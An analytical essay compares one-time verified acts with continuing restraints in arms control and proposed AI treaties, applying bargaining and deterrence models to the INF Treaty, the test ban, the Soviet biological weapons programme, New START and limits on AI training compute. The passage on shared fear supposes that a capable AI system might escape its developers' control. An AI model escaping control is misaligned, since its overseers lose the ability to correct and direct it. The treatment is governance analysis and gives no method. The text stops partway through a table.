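# One-time verified acts and continuing restraints in arms control and AI agreements

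## The two kinds of obligation

Arms control agreements, and the agreements that some researchers now propose for artificial intelligence (AI), require a party either to do something or to refrain from doing something. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, contains an example of each. It required the United States to destroy its ground-launched cruise missiles. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the steps, which were meant to prevent the missiles from being restored. A Soviet inspector had to record the type and number of the items. The Americans then had to cut each airframe lengthwise into two pieces, sever the wings and tail at places other than the assembly joints, and crush the front section. They could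 remove the warhead and guidance elements first. Afterwards, an American representative and the leader of the Soviet team confirmed the result in writing.

The same treaty banned both countries from flight-testing any missile of this class from then on (Reagan Library, 1987). No inspector could ever certify that promise as complete, because either country could say at most that it had not tested one yet.

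A *one-time act* is an obligation that a party meets through a single event others can check, such as destroying a declared stock. A *continuing restraint* is an obligation to refrain from an activity, or stay under a limit, for as long as the agreement lasts. The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and makes much the same distinction, writing that they set rules "either on undertaking some action or abstaining from it". Her general account of arms control emphasizes abstaining, with states giving up some military activity because they expect the adversary to give it up too.

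The two kinds of obligation are less distinct than their definitions suggest. A country that destroys a hundred missiles but keeps the factory running can build a hundred more, so destroying a stockpile achieves little without a ban on rebuilding it. The INF Treaty combined both obligations in one sentence, which required each party to eliminate its missiles and "not have such systems thereafter". Continuing restraints usually require a few one-time acts at the start, such as declaring what exists and installing monitoring equipment. A party can also turn part of a restraint into a one-time act by destroying the means of violating it, for instance by filling in the tunnels at a test site.

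*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), an analysis of six arms control cases, also treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. It defines the term by how far a process limits a state's capacity to re-arm. Its spectrum runs from a state that has given up all its weapons but kept the ability to produce them to a state that has given up both. The closer a state comes to giving up both, the less a promise not to rebuild has to cover, but some promise always remains because the knowledge of how to build the weapons outlasts the factories.

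### Three questions for placing an obligation

Most obligations fall between the pure cases, so it helps to ask of each one what someone must show to be true, how long it must stay true, and who could undo it and how hard that would be.

Compliance is easiest to show when it concerns particular objects in a particular place. An inspector can confirm that an airframe has been cut in two by looking at it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a much wider scope. Under its first article, as summarised in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* by the treaty's Vienna-based organisation, CTBTO, a state agrees not to carry out any nuclear explosion and to prevent any at any place under its jurisdiction or control. Showing compliance therefore means establishing a negative claim, that no explosion has occurred anywhere in an entire territory. Obligations to act often involve a negative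 claim too. An obligation to destroy *all* of one's missiles starts from a *baseline declaration*, a party's initial statement of what it holds and where. Inspectors can check each item on the list, but counting at declared sites cannot establish the list's *completeness*, meaning whether it covers everything the party holds.

The two kinds of obligation differ more clearly in how long they last. Destroying a given missile is finished the day it happens. The test ban has no end date, and neither did the INF Treaty's ban on possession, although that treaty provided for only thirteen years of inspections.

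Who could undo the obligation depends partly on how long it would take. For an act, the relevant measure is *reversal time*, which is how long a party would need to regain what the act removed. For a limit, it is *breakout time*, which is how long a party that starts to break the limit would need to reach the capability the limit was meant to prevent. It also matters whether the party can do this alone. A state can decide by itself to rebuild a missile, but it can recover material now in another country only if that country agrees to return it.

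### The vocabulary of AI agreements

An AI model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It stores what it has learned in its *model weights*, numbers that represent the strength of the connections inside it. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly, and a *training run* is one such process from start to finish. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the main stage of training for a general-purpose model at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After the run, the weights are a file, and anyone who obtains a copy has the model without having paid to train it.

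The specialised processors are called *AI chips*, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs). *Compute* can mean the chips themselves or the amount of calculation they perform. The usual unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which an agreement bans training or requires a party to declare it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ it gives for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

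A threshold of this kind limits the total number of operations, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, and a hundred would take about 290. A visitor who counts the chips in a building on one afternoon therefore cannot tell whether their owner is keeping to the limit.

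Most proposals nevertheless focus on controlling chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for this. Large clusters of chips are detectable, since they fill data centres and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because a seller or a government can keep a physical object from someone. Computing power is quantifiable. And very few firms can make the chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these advantages, because people can easily copy and share them. A party could delete its model weights in front of inspectors and keep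 a copy elsewhere.

Chips also look like a better target than the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so several modest data centres can do the work of a large one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the idea to trade through a pact against exporting large quantities of the best chips to states that do not comply with international safeguards.

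The weak point of a compute limit is that compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the main stage of training and from extra computation while a model is in use. Scher and colleagues also cite a historical trend of algorithmic improvement that cuts the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a fixed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 in a little over a year, which is partly why their draft restricts research as well as training. Destroying a missile has a lasting effect, but a fixed ceiling on training compute permits more capable models every year, even if everyone obeys it.

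### Five obligations compared

The table applies the three questions to five obligations, two of them about AI. Enriched uranium, in the second row, has a higher share than natural uranium of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges produce it. It fuels reactors and, when highly enriched, bombs.

| Obligation | What must someone show? | For how long? | Who could undo it, and at what cost? |
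|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapping a warship | One identifiable hull no longer exists as a ship | On the day; the fleet stays smaller until a replacement is ready | The owner, through years of shipyard work that is hard to hide |
| Shipping out enriched uranium | A measured quantity has left the country, and no hidden stock remains | On the day for the shipment; throughout the agreement for any limit on making more | The owner, by enriching again, which is quick if it kept its centrifuges; the recipient, by sending the material back |
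| Nuclear test ban | No nuclear explosion has taken place anywhere under the party's control | Indefinitely | Any party with a device ready, in one explosion, at the price of other states' reaction |
| Destroying AI chips | The chips on a list no longer work, and the list was complete | On the day for those chips; throughout the agreement for new ones | The owner, by buying or making more; slow only if the chip factories have gone too |
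| Ban on large training runs | No run at any site has gone over the threshold | Every day of the agreement | Any party that still has enough chips, in the weeks or months that a run takes |

Scrapping a warship comes closest to a pure one-time act, because building a new hull takes so long and is so visible that the ban on replacing the ship is nearly self-enforcing. Shipping uranium abroad, as Iran did under the 2015 nuclear deal, is further from a one-time act. It puts that material out of reach, but its lasting effect depends on what happens to the centrifuges at home.

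Destroying chips could fall almost anywhere between the warship and the training ban. Scher and colleagues concede that their own draft, which lets existing chips survive under monitoring, may leave breakout time too short for other countries to step in. If the world decommissioned both the chips and the industry that makes them, they think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. That estimate is a rough judgement, not the result of a model, but it implies a long delay. The delay depends as much on the factories as on the chips. If a treaty destroyed chips but left the factories to sell new ones, the pause would be of unknown length, and the treaty would then depend on a continuing restraint.

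The two bans in the table differ from the acts in that a party that breaks a ban keeps what the breach produced. A country that tests a weapon keeps the measurements, and a developer that completes a forbidden training run can copy the weights before inspectors arrive. Even a quick return to compliance does not undo these gains, so a restraint can be easier to break permanently than an act is to reverse.

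The test ban also shows that states can observe a restraint before it becomes law. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, but *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists it as not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The CTBTO nonetheless credits it with a strong global norm against testing. The CTBTO is assessing its own treaty, so its claim deserves some caution, but the case suggests that states may restrain themselves for reasons other than a binding legal duty.

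### Verification and enforcement

*Verification* covers the processes and tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically, as Scher and Thiergart put it, by detecting violations. A state needs no permission to use *national technical means*, which are its own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, and the INF Treaty obliged each side not to interfere with the other's. Other verification requires access. According to Vaynman, more intrusive monitoring makes detection faster and more likely, but it can also show an adversary things unrelated to the deal. This is the *transparency–security trade-off*. George Shultz, then US secretary of state, raised it in 1988 when he told colleagues that they would have to weigh how intrusive the inspections they demanded should be against the effect on America's own security.

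*Enforcement* is what the other parties do about a breach, from protests and sanctions up to sabotage or force. It depends on *timely detection*, which means discovering the breach early enough to respond before the violator benefits. Neither verification nor enforcement involves a judge who can compel a great power to comply. The INF Treaty provided only a commission where the two sides could discuss compliance, and either could withdraw on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. *The Irreversibility Paradox* points out that nearly all arms control treaties contain a similar withdrawal clause.

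A treaty between rivals holds only while each side expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. When the obligation is to destroy a missile, this condition has to hold only until the missile has been cut up, but a promise not to test another one depends on it every day, including under later leaders who had no part in making the promise.

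## Why parties break continuing limits

Game theorists usually study this daily choice as a *repeated prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two states have agreed to stay under a limit. Each does best if it cheats while the other complies and worst if it complies while the other cheats. If they chose only once, each would cheat, because cheating leaves it better off whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. When the choice repeats, each state can expect that if it cheats today, the other will stop cooperating tomorrow. In every period, it therefore weighs the gain from cheating now against all the later cooperation it would lose.

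In the version that Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, works out, a great deal depends on how quickly the other side finds out. Mutual compliance produces gains worth 1 a year, of which one state receives a share z and the other receives the rest. A state that cheats while the other complies receives a, which is more than 1, and each state pays a cost c for every year in which cooperation has broken down. The letter r stands for the rate at which states discount the future, and Δ for the detection lag, meaning the time before the victim notices a breach and responds. If both sides stop cooperating for good after the first breach they observe, the state with share z will keep the agreement as long as

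rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

In an invented example, a is 2, c is 0.5 and r is 10 per cent a year. A state that receives half of the gains will comply if the other side would discover and answer a breach within about 5.1 years. A state that receives only a fifth of the gains has less to lose, so it will comply only if that lag is no more than about 3.3 years. If the discount rate rises to 50 per cent, as it might for a leader who doubts he will be in office next year, even a state that receives half of the gains will comply only if the lag is no more than about one year. If there were no lag, a state would gain nothing by cheating, and there would be no enforcement problem.

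### Bargaining over a limit that is meant to last

Most scholars concluded from the repeated game that cooperation becomes easier the more states care about the future. Fearon accepts this for enforcement but argues that states must first agree on terms, and that a long future makes them bargain harder. If a cap on missiles will last for decades, a state that wins slightly better terms will benefit for decades, and it loses little by comparison if it holds out for another year.

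He models the negotiation as a *war of attrition*, in which two states each wait for the other to give in. There are two possible deals. One gives the first state a share x of the gains and the other gives it a smaller share y. Both states pay their yearly costs c₁ and c₂ until one concedes. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In one of Fearon's examples, the whole gain is at stake (x = 1, y = 0), each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. The expected delay is one year, and the states settle within that year about 63 per cent of the time. The expected delay rises to two years at a discount rate of 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent.

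The result partly depends on assuming that only two deals are available. Real negotiators can usually compromise, and in models where they can do so and know each other's interests, they typically agree at once. When they are unsure of each other's interests, long delays are possible but not inevitable, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer. He also finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time. That gives negotiators a reason to put an end date on a limit, although they must bargain again when it expires.

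Fearon's argument also implies that a good record of compliance with existing treaties is weak evidence about a limit that nobody has yet tried, such as one on AI training, where the temptation to cheat may be much larger. Some scholars of international law think the fear of cheating is exaggerated, because states generally comply with the agreements they sign and enforcement has played little part in this. But states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a limit that they expect the other side to break, so the treaties that exist are mostly the ones that looked enforceable beforehand.

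### When a limit can hold without inspections

A second model, from Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), separates the temptation to cheat from the chance of getting caught. In it, one state might arm and another watches it. (The results are similar when both can arm.) The states dispute something, such as territory or influence, that is worth 1 in each period. Each period runs as follows.

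1. The monitoring state either takes a costly action against the other, which could be an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a division of what they dispute.
2. The arming state accepts or rejects the offer. If it rejects, costly conflict follows.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in new arms.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone knows at once, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. If it fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt at the start of the next period.

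An arms control deal adds a bargain to this sequence. The arming state promises not to invest, and the monitoring state makes more generous offers than it otherwise would. If it catches the other investing, the deal ends. Seven symbols are enough to say when such a deal can hold:

- δ (delta) is the discount factor, the weight both sides give to a payoff one period later. It lies between 0 and 1.
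- k is the cost of one period's investment in arms.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period's investment succeeds.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- W is what the future is worth to the arming state once it has new arms.
- V is what the future is worth to it if the other side catches it before it has them and the deal collapses. The difference W − V is the temptation to cheat.
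- S is the surplus, the amount by which the deal leaves the two sides together better off than they would be without it.

In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman derive the condition by comparing two choices. A state that complies can expect at most V + S from the next period on, because the monitoring state would rather end the deal than give away more than the whole surplus. A state that cheats pays k now. With probability λ it succeeds and has W. With probability (1 − λ)τ it fails and gets caught, which leaves it with V. Otherwise it has failed but nobody has noticed, the deal continues, and it still has V + S. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

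δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The left side is the surplus multiplied by the chance that cheating ends the deal. The right side is the expected gain from a new weapon minus the cost of trying for it. A deal without inspections is possible if and only if this condition holds when τ is set by what satellites, spies and intercepted communications can achieve on their own.

This example uses δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and S = 1, which are illustrative values that nobody has measured for any real treaty. With this discount factor, everything the two states dispute, now and in future, is worth 20, so the deal saves them a twentieth of the total. The left side of the condition becomes 0.095 + 0.855τ and the right side becomes 0.095(W − V) − 0.1. For a temptation (W − V) of 6, the chance of detection in each period (τ) must be at least 0.44. The minimum rises to 0.66 for a temptation of 8 and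 0.88 for 10, and for 12 it would be 1.11, which is impossible. The middle column of the table gives these results, and the other columns repeat the calculation for a state that arms more slowly or more quickly.

| Temptation (W − V) | Detection chance needed if λ = 0.05 | If λ = 0.10 | If λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.66 | No chance suffices |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.88 | No chance suffices |
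| 12 | 0.47 | No chance suffices | No chance suffices |

Even certain detection can fail to deter, because the monitoring state detects the breach one period late, and by then the cheat has had a chance of λ to finish. If the monitoring state could check and respond twice as often, each period would be half as long. The cost and the chance of success per period would also roughly halve, and δ would rise to about 0.975. A temptation of 12 would then require a detection chance of only about 0.52 in each of the shorter periods. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods and show that good enough monitoring can then always support a deal, provided that the monitoring reveals nothing of military use. The impossible cells in the table therefore illustrate the problem of timely detection, in which the monitoring state reacts too slowly.

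A total ban can be harder to keep than a high limit. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none.

Their historical evidence fits the condition reasonably well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, and relied on spies and press reports to check compliance. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civil to military production and outsiders could hardly tell the two apart. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964 but succeeded with a similar limit in 1972, after satellites improved each side's view of the other. The two authors chose these cases to illustrate a theory, and nobody knew λ or W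 at the time, so the cases support the direction of the argument more than any particular threshold.

The model also leaves out false alarms. According to the paper, a modest number would not change the results, but a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state that expects to be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

### Secret breach, open breach and lawful exit

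A state that no longer wants to observe a limit can break it openly, use a withdrawal clause, or let the agreement expire, instead of cheating in secret. These three routes differ in how much warning they give and in what the departing state loses.

In the model, the one advantage of secrecy is that a cheating state keeps receiving the benefits of the deal until it is detected. Compared with arming openly, this is worth up to δ(1 − λ)(1 − τ)S per period. In the worked example, that is about 0.48 when the detection chance is 0.44, but only about 0.10 when it is 0.88. Better monitoring therefore deters some breaches and makes a state that is determined to arm more likely to do so openly.

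An open breach brings an immediate response, but Coe and Vaynman point out that it can also protect the state that commits it. A state that has let inspectors in may fear that the other side will use what the inspectors have learned to attack it. If it shuts the inspectors out before arming, it gives up secrecy but denies the other side that advantage.

Lawful exit gives other states the most warning, six months under the INF Treaty. But the departing state can build at full speed without having to hide anything, and it can truthfully say it broke no promise. This suits large projects that could not stay secret for long. Japan, for example, gave notice before it built beyond the interwar naval limits. Other states may find a lawful exit as alarming as a breach, because it leads to the same weapons. The notice period helps them only if they can do something useful in that time.

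### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In the clearest large case of secret breach, the Soviet Union began violating the Biological Weapons Convention almost as soon as it made the commitment. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It also required a one-time act: each party had to destroy its existing stocks, or divert them to peaceful use, within nine months. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, said in 1975 that it had no such weapons to destroy.

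By then Soviet leaders had already set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that looked civilian but worked largely for the military. It grew into the biggest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, and developed weapons from diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected otherwise and raised the matter publicly in 1980, but it could not prove its case. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was not able to visit the city until the 1990s. It mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik had already defected to Britain in 1989 and described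 the Soviet biological weapons programme from the inside. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Almost everything in Coe and Vaynman's condition favoured Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. The chance of detection was low because the convention provides for no inspections and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from above. Soviet microbiologists were skilled enough that a weapons programme was likely to succeed. The Soviet leadership also had only a weak response to fear, since a party that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak gave the United States good reason to suspect the programme, it continued for more than a decade.

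Beliefs about the other side also mattered. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their abandoned facilities in 1991. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that believes the other is already cheating sees no cooperation to preserve, so without verification a false suspicion can damage a treaty as much as a real breach.

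### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, broke down differently. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors at such a time. Russia also stopped the data exchanges the treaty required, but both sides said they still observed the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

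The limits continued for about three years without the treaty's verification system. Under the model, this could make sense for both sides. Each already had so many warheads that a few hundred more would have changed little, so the temptation to break the limits was small. Each could also count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. But satellites cannot easily show how many warheads each missile carries, which inspectors used to check. Each government's claim to have stayed under 1,550 warheads was therefore much harder to confirm than its claims about missiles.

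New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep its ceilings for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump called the offer a good idea that October but did not take it up. After the treaty expired, he described it as a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, told diplomats in Geneva that a treaty with Russia alone was inappropriate while China was building up its forces. Russia answered that Britain and France should also take part. Russian officials also accused the United States of violating the treaty.

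Reports conflict on what the two sides agreed next. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast of 7 February, the specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks went on. The Russian newspaper Kommersant later treated a six-month arrangement as fact in *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* (2026). But when reporters asked about it in February, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said it was hard to imagine any informal extension in this field. Neither government has published a text. The arrangement, if there was one, seems to have consisted of each side watching what the other did.

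Six months after the expiry, Kommersant reported that Russia was still willing to stay under the old ceilings as long as the United States did, but a Russian foreign ministry source told the paper that no talks on the subject were under way. In late September Peskov said that talks should have started "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

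New START therefore suffered an open breach of its inspection and data rules and then lawfully expired. Accusations of cheating played a part, but the immediate reason that nothing replaced it is closer to Fearon's argument about bargaining. Each government says it wants an agreement, but each is holding out over who must join it. On the morning of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that China had responded to requests for restraint by asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. Xi Jinping's statement, however, omitted the usual Chinese condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

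### Incentives to break a limit on AI training

No state has yet accepted an international limit on AI training, so there are no breaches to study. The model can still show which beliefs and circumstances would make such a limit hard to keep. Here k is the cost of a secret training run, λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the forbidden capability, and τ is the chance that other states notice in time. A great power can easily afford a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so k would do little to deter it from cheating.

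The temptation W − V depends mainly on what a government thinks an advanced system would do for it. If it expects better software and somewhat better weapons, the gain from cheating is modest. But it may expect the first such system to bring a lead so large that nobody could challenge it afterwards, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. W could then approach the value of everything the two sides dispute. In the worked example, the limit needs a 44 per cent chance of detection when the temptation is 6, but even certain detection cannot protect it when the temptation is 12. A false belief has the same effect as a true one, so a government may break an agreement, or attack a rival it suspects of breaking one, for an advantage that does not exist.

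Coe and Vaynman's comparison of a hundred warheads with none also applies here. A low ceiling on training means a cheat has further to go before it has a decisive system, which lowers λ. But it also means nobody else has a system that could offset the cheat's, which raises W. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly a secret programme could get from the ceiling to a decisive system.

#### The leader and the laggard

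The state with the most advanced AI industry would be harder to deter from cheating than the state behind it. The leader has more chips, more experienced researchers and less distance to cover, so its chance of success in any period is higher. In the table, at a temptation of 6, deterring a state with λ = 0.15 requires a detection chance of 0.76, while deterring a state with λ = 0.05 requires only 0.15. The slower state might gain more from cheating, because it would move from second place to first, but even at a temptation of 10, deterring it would require a detection chance of only 0.36.

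The terms of a freeze give the laggard less reason to comply, which counts against seeing the leader as the more dangerous partner. A freeze preserves the leader's position, so the leader gains from compliance as well as from cheating, while the laggard has to accept second place for as long as the freeze lasts. In Fearon's model, the laggard is the state with the smaller share z, and it complies only if the other side would catch it sooner. Fearon adds that a state will accept a worse deal if it would suffer more without one, so a laggard that expected to lose an open race badly might still accept the freeze. A laggard that thought it was catching up would have much less reason to accept.

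The two sides would also worry about different things. The leader would mainly fear that a secret project catches up with it, perhaps with stolen weights. The laggard would mainly fear that the leader uses its existing chips to finish quickly and then announces the result. An agreement could try to even out the terms, for example by giving the laggard access to the benefits of existing systems or by requiring the leader to shut down more of its chips. Each of these measures would be one more thing for the two governments to bargain over.

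#### Better algorithms and small violations

If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a fixed ceiling on lawful training will become less restrictive and hidden chips will become more valuable. After three years, a secret cluster of 1,000 chips could do what would have taken about 27,000 at the start. It would be no easier to find, because it would use the same amount of power and floor space.

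The effect on the temptation is smaller than this suggests, because states that comply benefit from the same public research. A state that cheats by using ten times the permitted computation keeps a tenfold advantage, whatever the algorithms. But as algorithms improve, the same advantage brings it closer to a decisive capability. If a system would transform the balance of power at some level of ability, each year of progress reduces the size of the violation needed to reach that level, and λ and W rise together. Suppose, again only for illustration, that this raises a temptation of 6 by a fifth each year, with λ held at 0.1. Even if the parties do nothing differently, the detection chance that the agreement needs climbs from 0.44 to about 0.92 in three years, and in the fourth year no level of detection is enough.

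A ban on publishing new methods would slow this down, but it could also give a state that does secret research an advantage over its rivals. The parties could instead lower the ceiling every year. That would keep the permitted level of ability roughly constant, but the parties would have to negotiate the ceiling each year, and every state has an interest in the exact number.

AI training differs from the model in another way that favours cheating. Coe and Vaynman treat an unsuccessful investment in arms as a loss, but a developer caught halfway through a training run still has the partly trained weights. A government may also comply in good faith while a company on its territory does not. The government then has to detect the breach itself and persuade its rivals that it did not order the company to cheat.

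#### When both sides fear the technology

All of this assumes that a state would want the forbidden system once it had one. Many AI researchers think that a sufficiently capable AI system might escape its developers' control, a risk that missiles do not pose. A government that believes this has less to gain from building such a system, and so less reason to break the limit.

In the same example, let V be 6 and W be 18, which gives the temptation of 12 that no chance of detection could deter. Suppose the government thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the system it builds will escape control and leave it with nothing. The expected value of success falls from 18 to 12 and the temptation from 12 to 6, so a detection chance of 0.44 is enough to deter cheating. If it puts the chance of disaster slightly above one half, it has no reason to cheat even with no chance of detection. Shared fear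 can also increase the surplus S, because an agreement that prevents an unrestrained race is worth more to both sides if they think the race would probably end in disaster. Doubling S from 1 to 2, with the temptation still at 12, lowers the required detection chance to about 0.50.

This reply is sound only if each government fears its own system. A government that trusts its own engineers but not its rival's is no less tempted to break the limit, and has an added reason to finish first. Each side must also believe that the other is afraid, and fear is hard to verify and easy to fake. The fear may not last, either. If safety research makes advanced systems look more controllable, the temptation returns while the agreement is still in force.

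Earlier weapons are only a partial guide. The joint statement from Shenzhen repeated the words Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but the three presidents agreed on no limits. However, a state can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, so fear of nuclear war gives it only a weak reason not to build more. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, since a pathogen can infect the people who make it. Soviet leaders knew after 1979 that their own anthrax had killed Soviet citizens, and they continued the weapons program. But an accident that kills dozens gives a government far less reason to stop than a risk to its own survival would.

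## What remains to be enforced after a one-time act

A one-time act largely frees the *performing party*, the side that carries it out, from this kind of temptation. But states rarely disarm for nothing. The *compensating party* offers money, relief from sanctions or a promise of security in return, and must deliver much of this after the weapons are gone. By then the performing party can no longer threaten to keep the weapons, or use them if the other side attacks. It could try to rebuild them, but it would be at its weakest while it did so.

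The act therefore leaves a continuing obligation, which now rests on the payer. Each day the payer must choose whether to keep its commitment, much as a state under an arms limit does, except that the side it would cheat can no longer punish it.

### Why the payer's promise is weak

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides would like to rely on a promise, but its maker will have reason to break it later. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives it as one reason rational governments may fight even though both would be better off with a settlement. The problem arises when power is shifting. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to exploit its new position, but it will later be able to demand more, and its rival will have to accept. The rival can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

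This can happen even if neither side is greedy or deceitful. In Fearon's model, each government understands the other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. The distrust comes from the situation, so assurances of goodwill do not remove it.

A concession can shift the balance of power between states, as can faster economic growth in one of them. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use the islands to press them for more. A war followed that both governments would have preferred to avoid. Disarmament is the same type of concession, because the weapons a state gives up also protect the rest of the bargain.

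Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when such a bargain fails. Two sides divide something worth 1 in every period, and B is the value today of all those periods together. M₁ is the least that the payer can secure for itself by force, and M₂ is the least that the performing party can secure. The bargain fails if

δM₁(after) − M₁(before) > B − [M₁(before) + M₂(before)]

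where δ is again the discount factor. The left side measures how much stronger the payer becomes. The right side is the surplus, meaning what the two sides save by not fighting.

The condition follows from the limit on what the payer can credibly promise. The payer can hand over everything in dispute today, which is worth 1. It can also promise a share of the future, but that promise is credible only if it leaves the payer with at least as much as its new strength could secure. Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(after)], and the performing party will refuse if it can do better by staying armed.

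Suppose that δ is 0.9, so that B is 10, and that each side can secure 4 while both are armed. If disarmament raises the payer's minimum from 4 to 6, its best credible offer is 1 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.6. This is more than the 4 the performing party can secure while armed, so a deal is possible. If disarmament raises the payer's minimum to 8, the best offer falls to 2.8 and the performing party keeps its weapons. A deal becomes impossible once the minimum exceeds about 6.7. Powell writes about states that choose between war and peace, whereas a state that others ask to disarm can decline. The comparison is the same if M₂ stands for what that state can secure by keeping its arms.

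This calculation includes only what force can secure. A payer may also risk losing trade, alliances or its reputation, and most proposed remedies depend on these.

### Dividing a bargain into steps

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the best-known remedy in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to cheat, and because each expects this, neither wants to pay first. If they split the million into many small contributions and take turns, neither ever risks more than one contribution. The early contributions also let each side show that it understands the value of being trusted.

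The same method applies to disarmament. Suppose a payer owes 120 for an act worth 150 to it. Its *outside stake* is whatever it would lose outside the bargain by defaulting, such as trade or the chance of later agreements. If the other party completes the whole act before being paid, the payer saves 120 by defaulting, so the payment is safe only if the outside stake is above 120.

The parties could divide the act into ten equal parts, each worth 15 to the payer, who pays 12 after each part. If the payer defaults, the performing party stops, so the payer saves 12 but loses a gain of 3 on every remaining part.

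| Payment due | Saved by defaulting | Later gains lost | Outside stake must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 27 | 0 |
| 5th | 12 | 15 | 0 |
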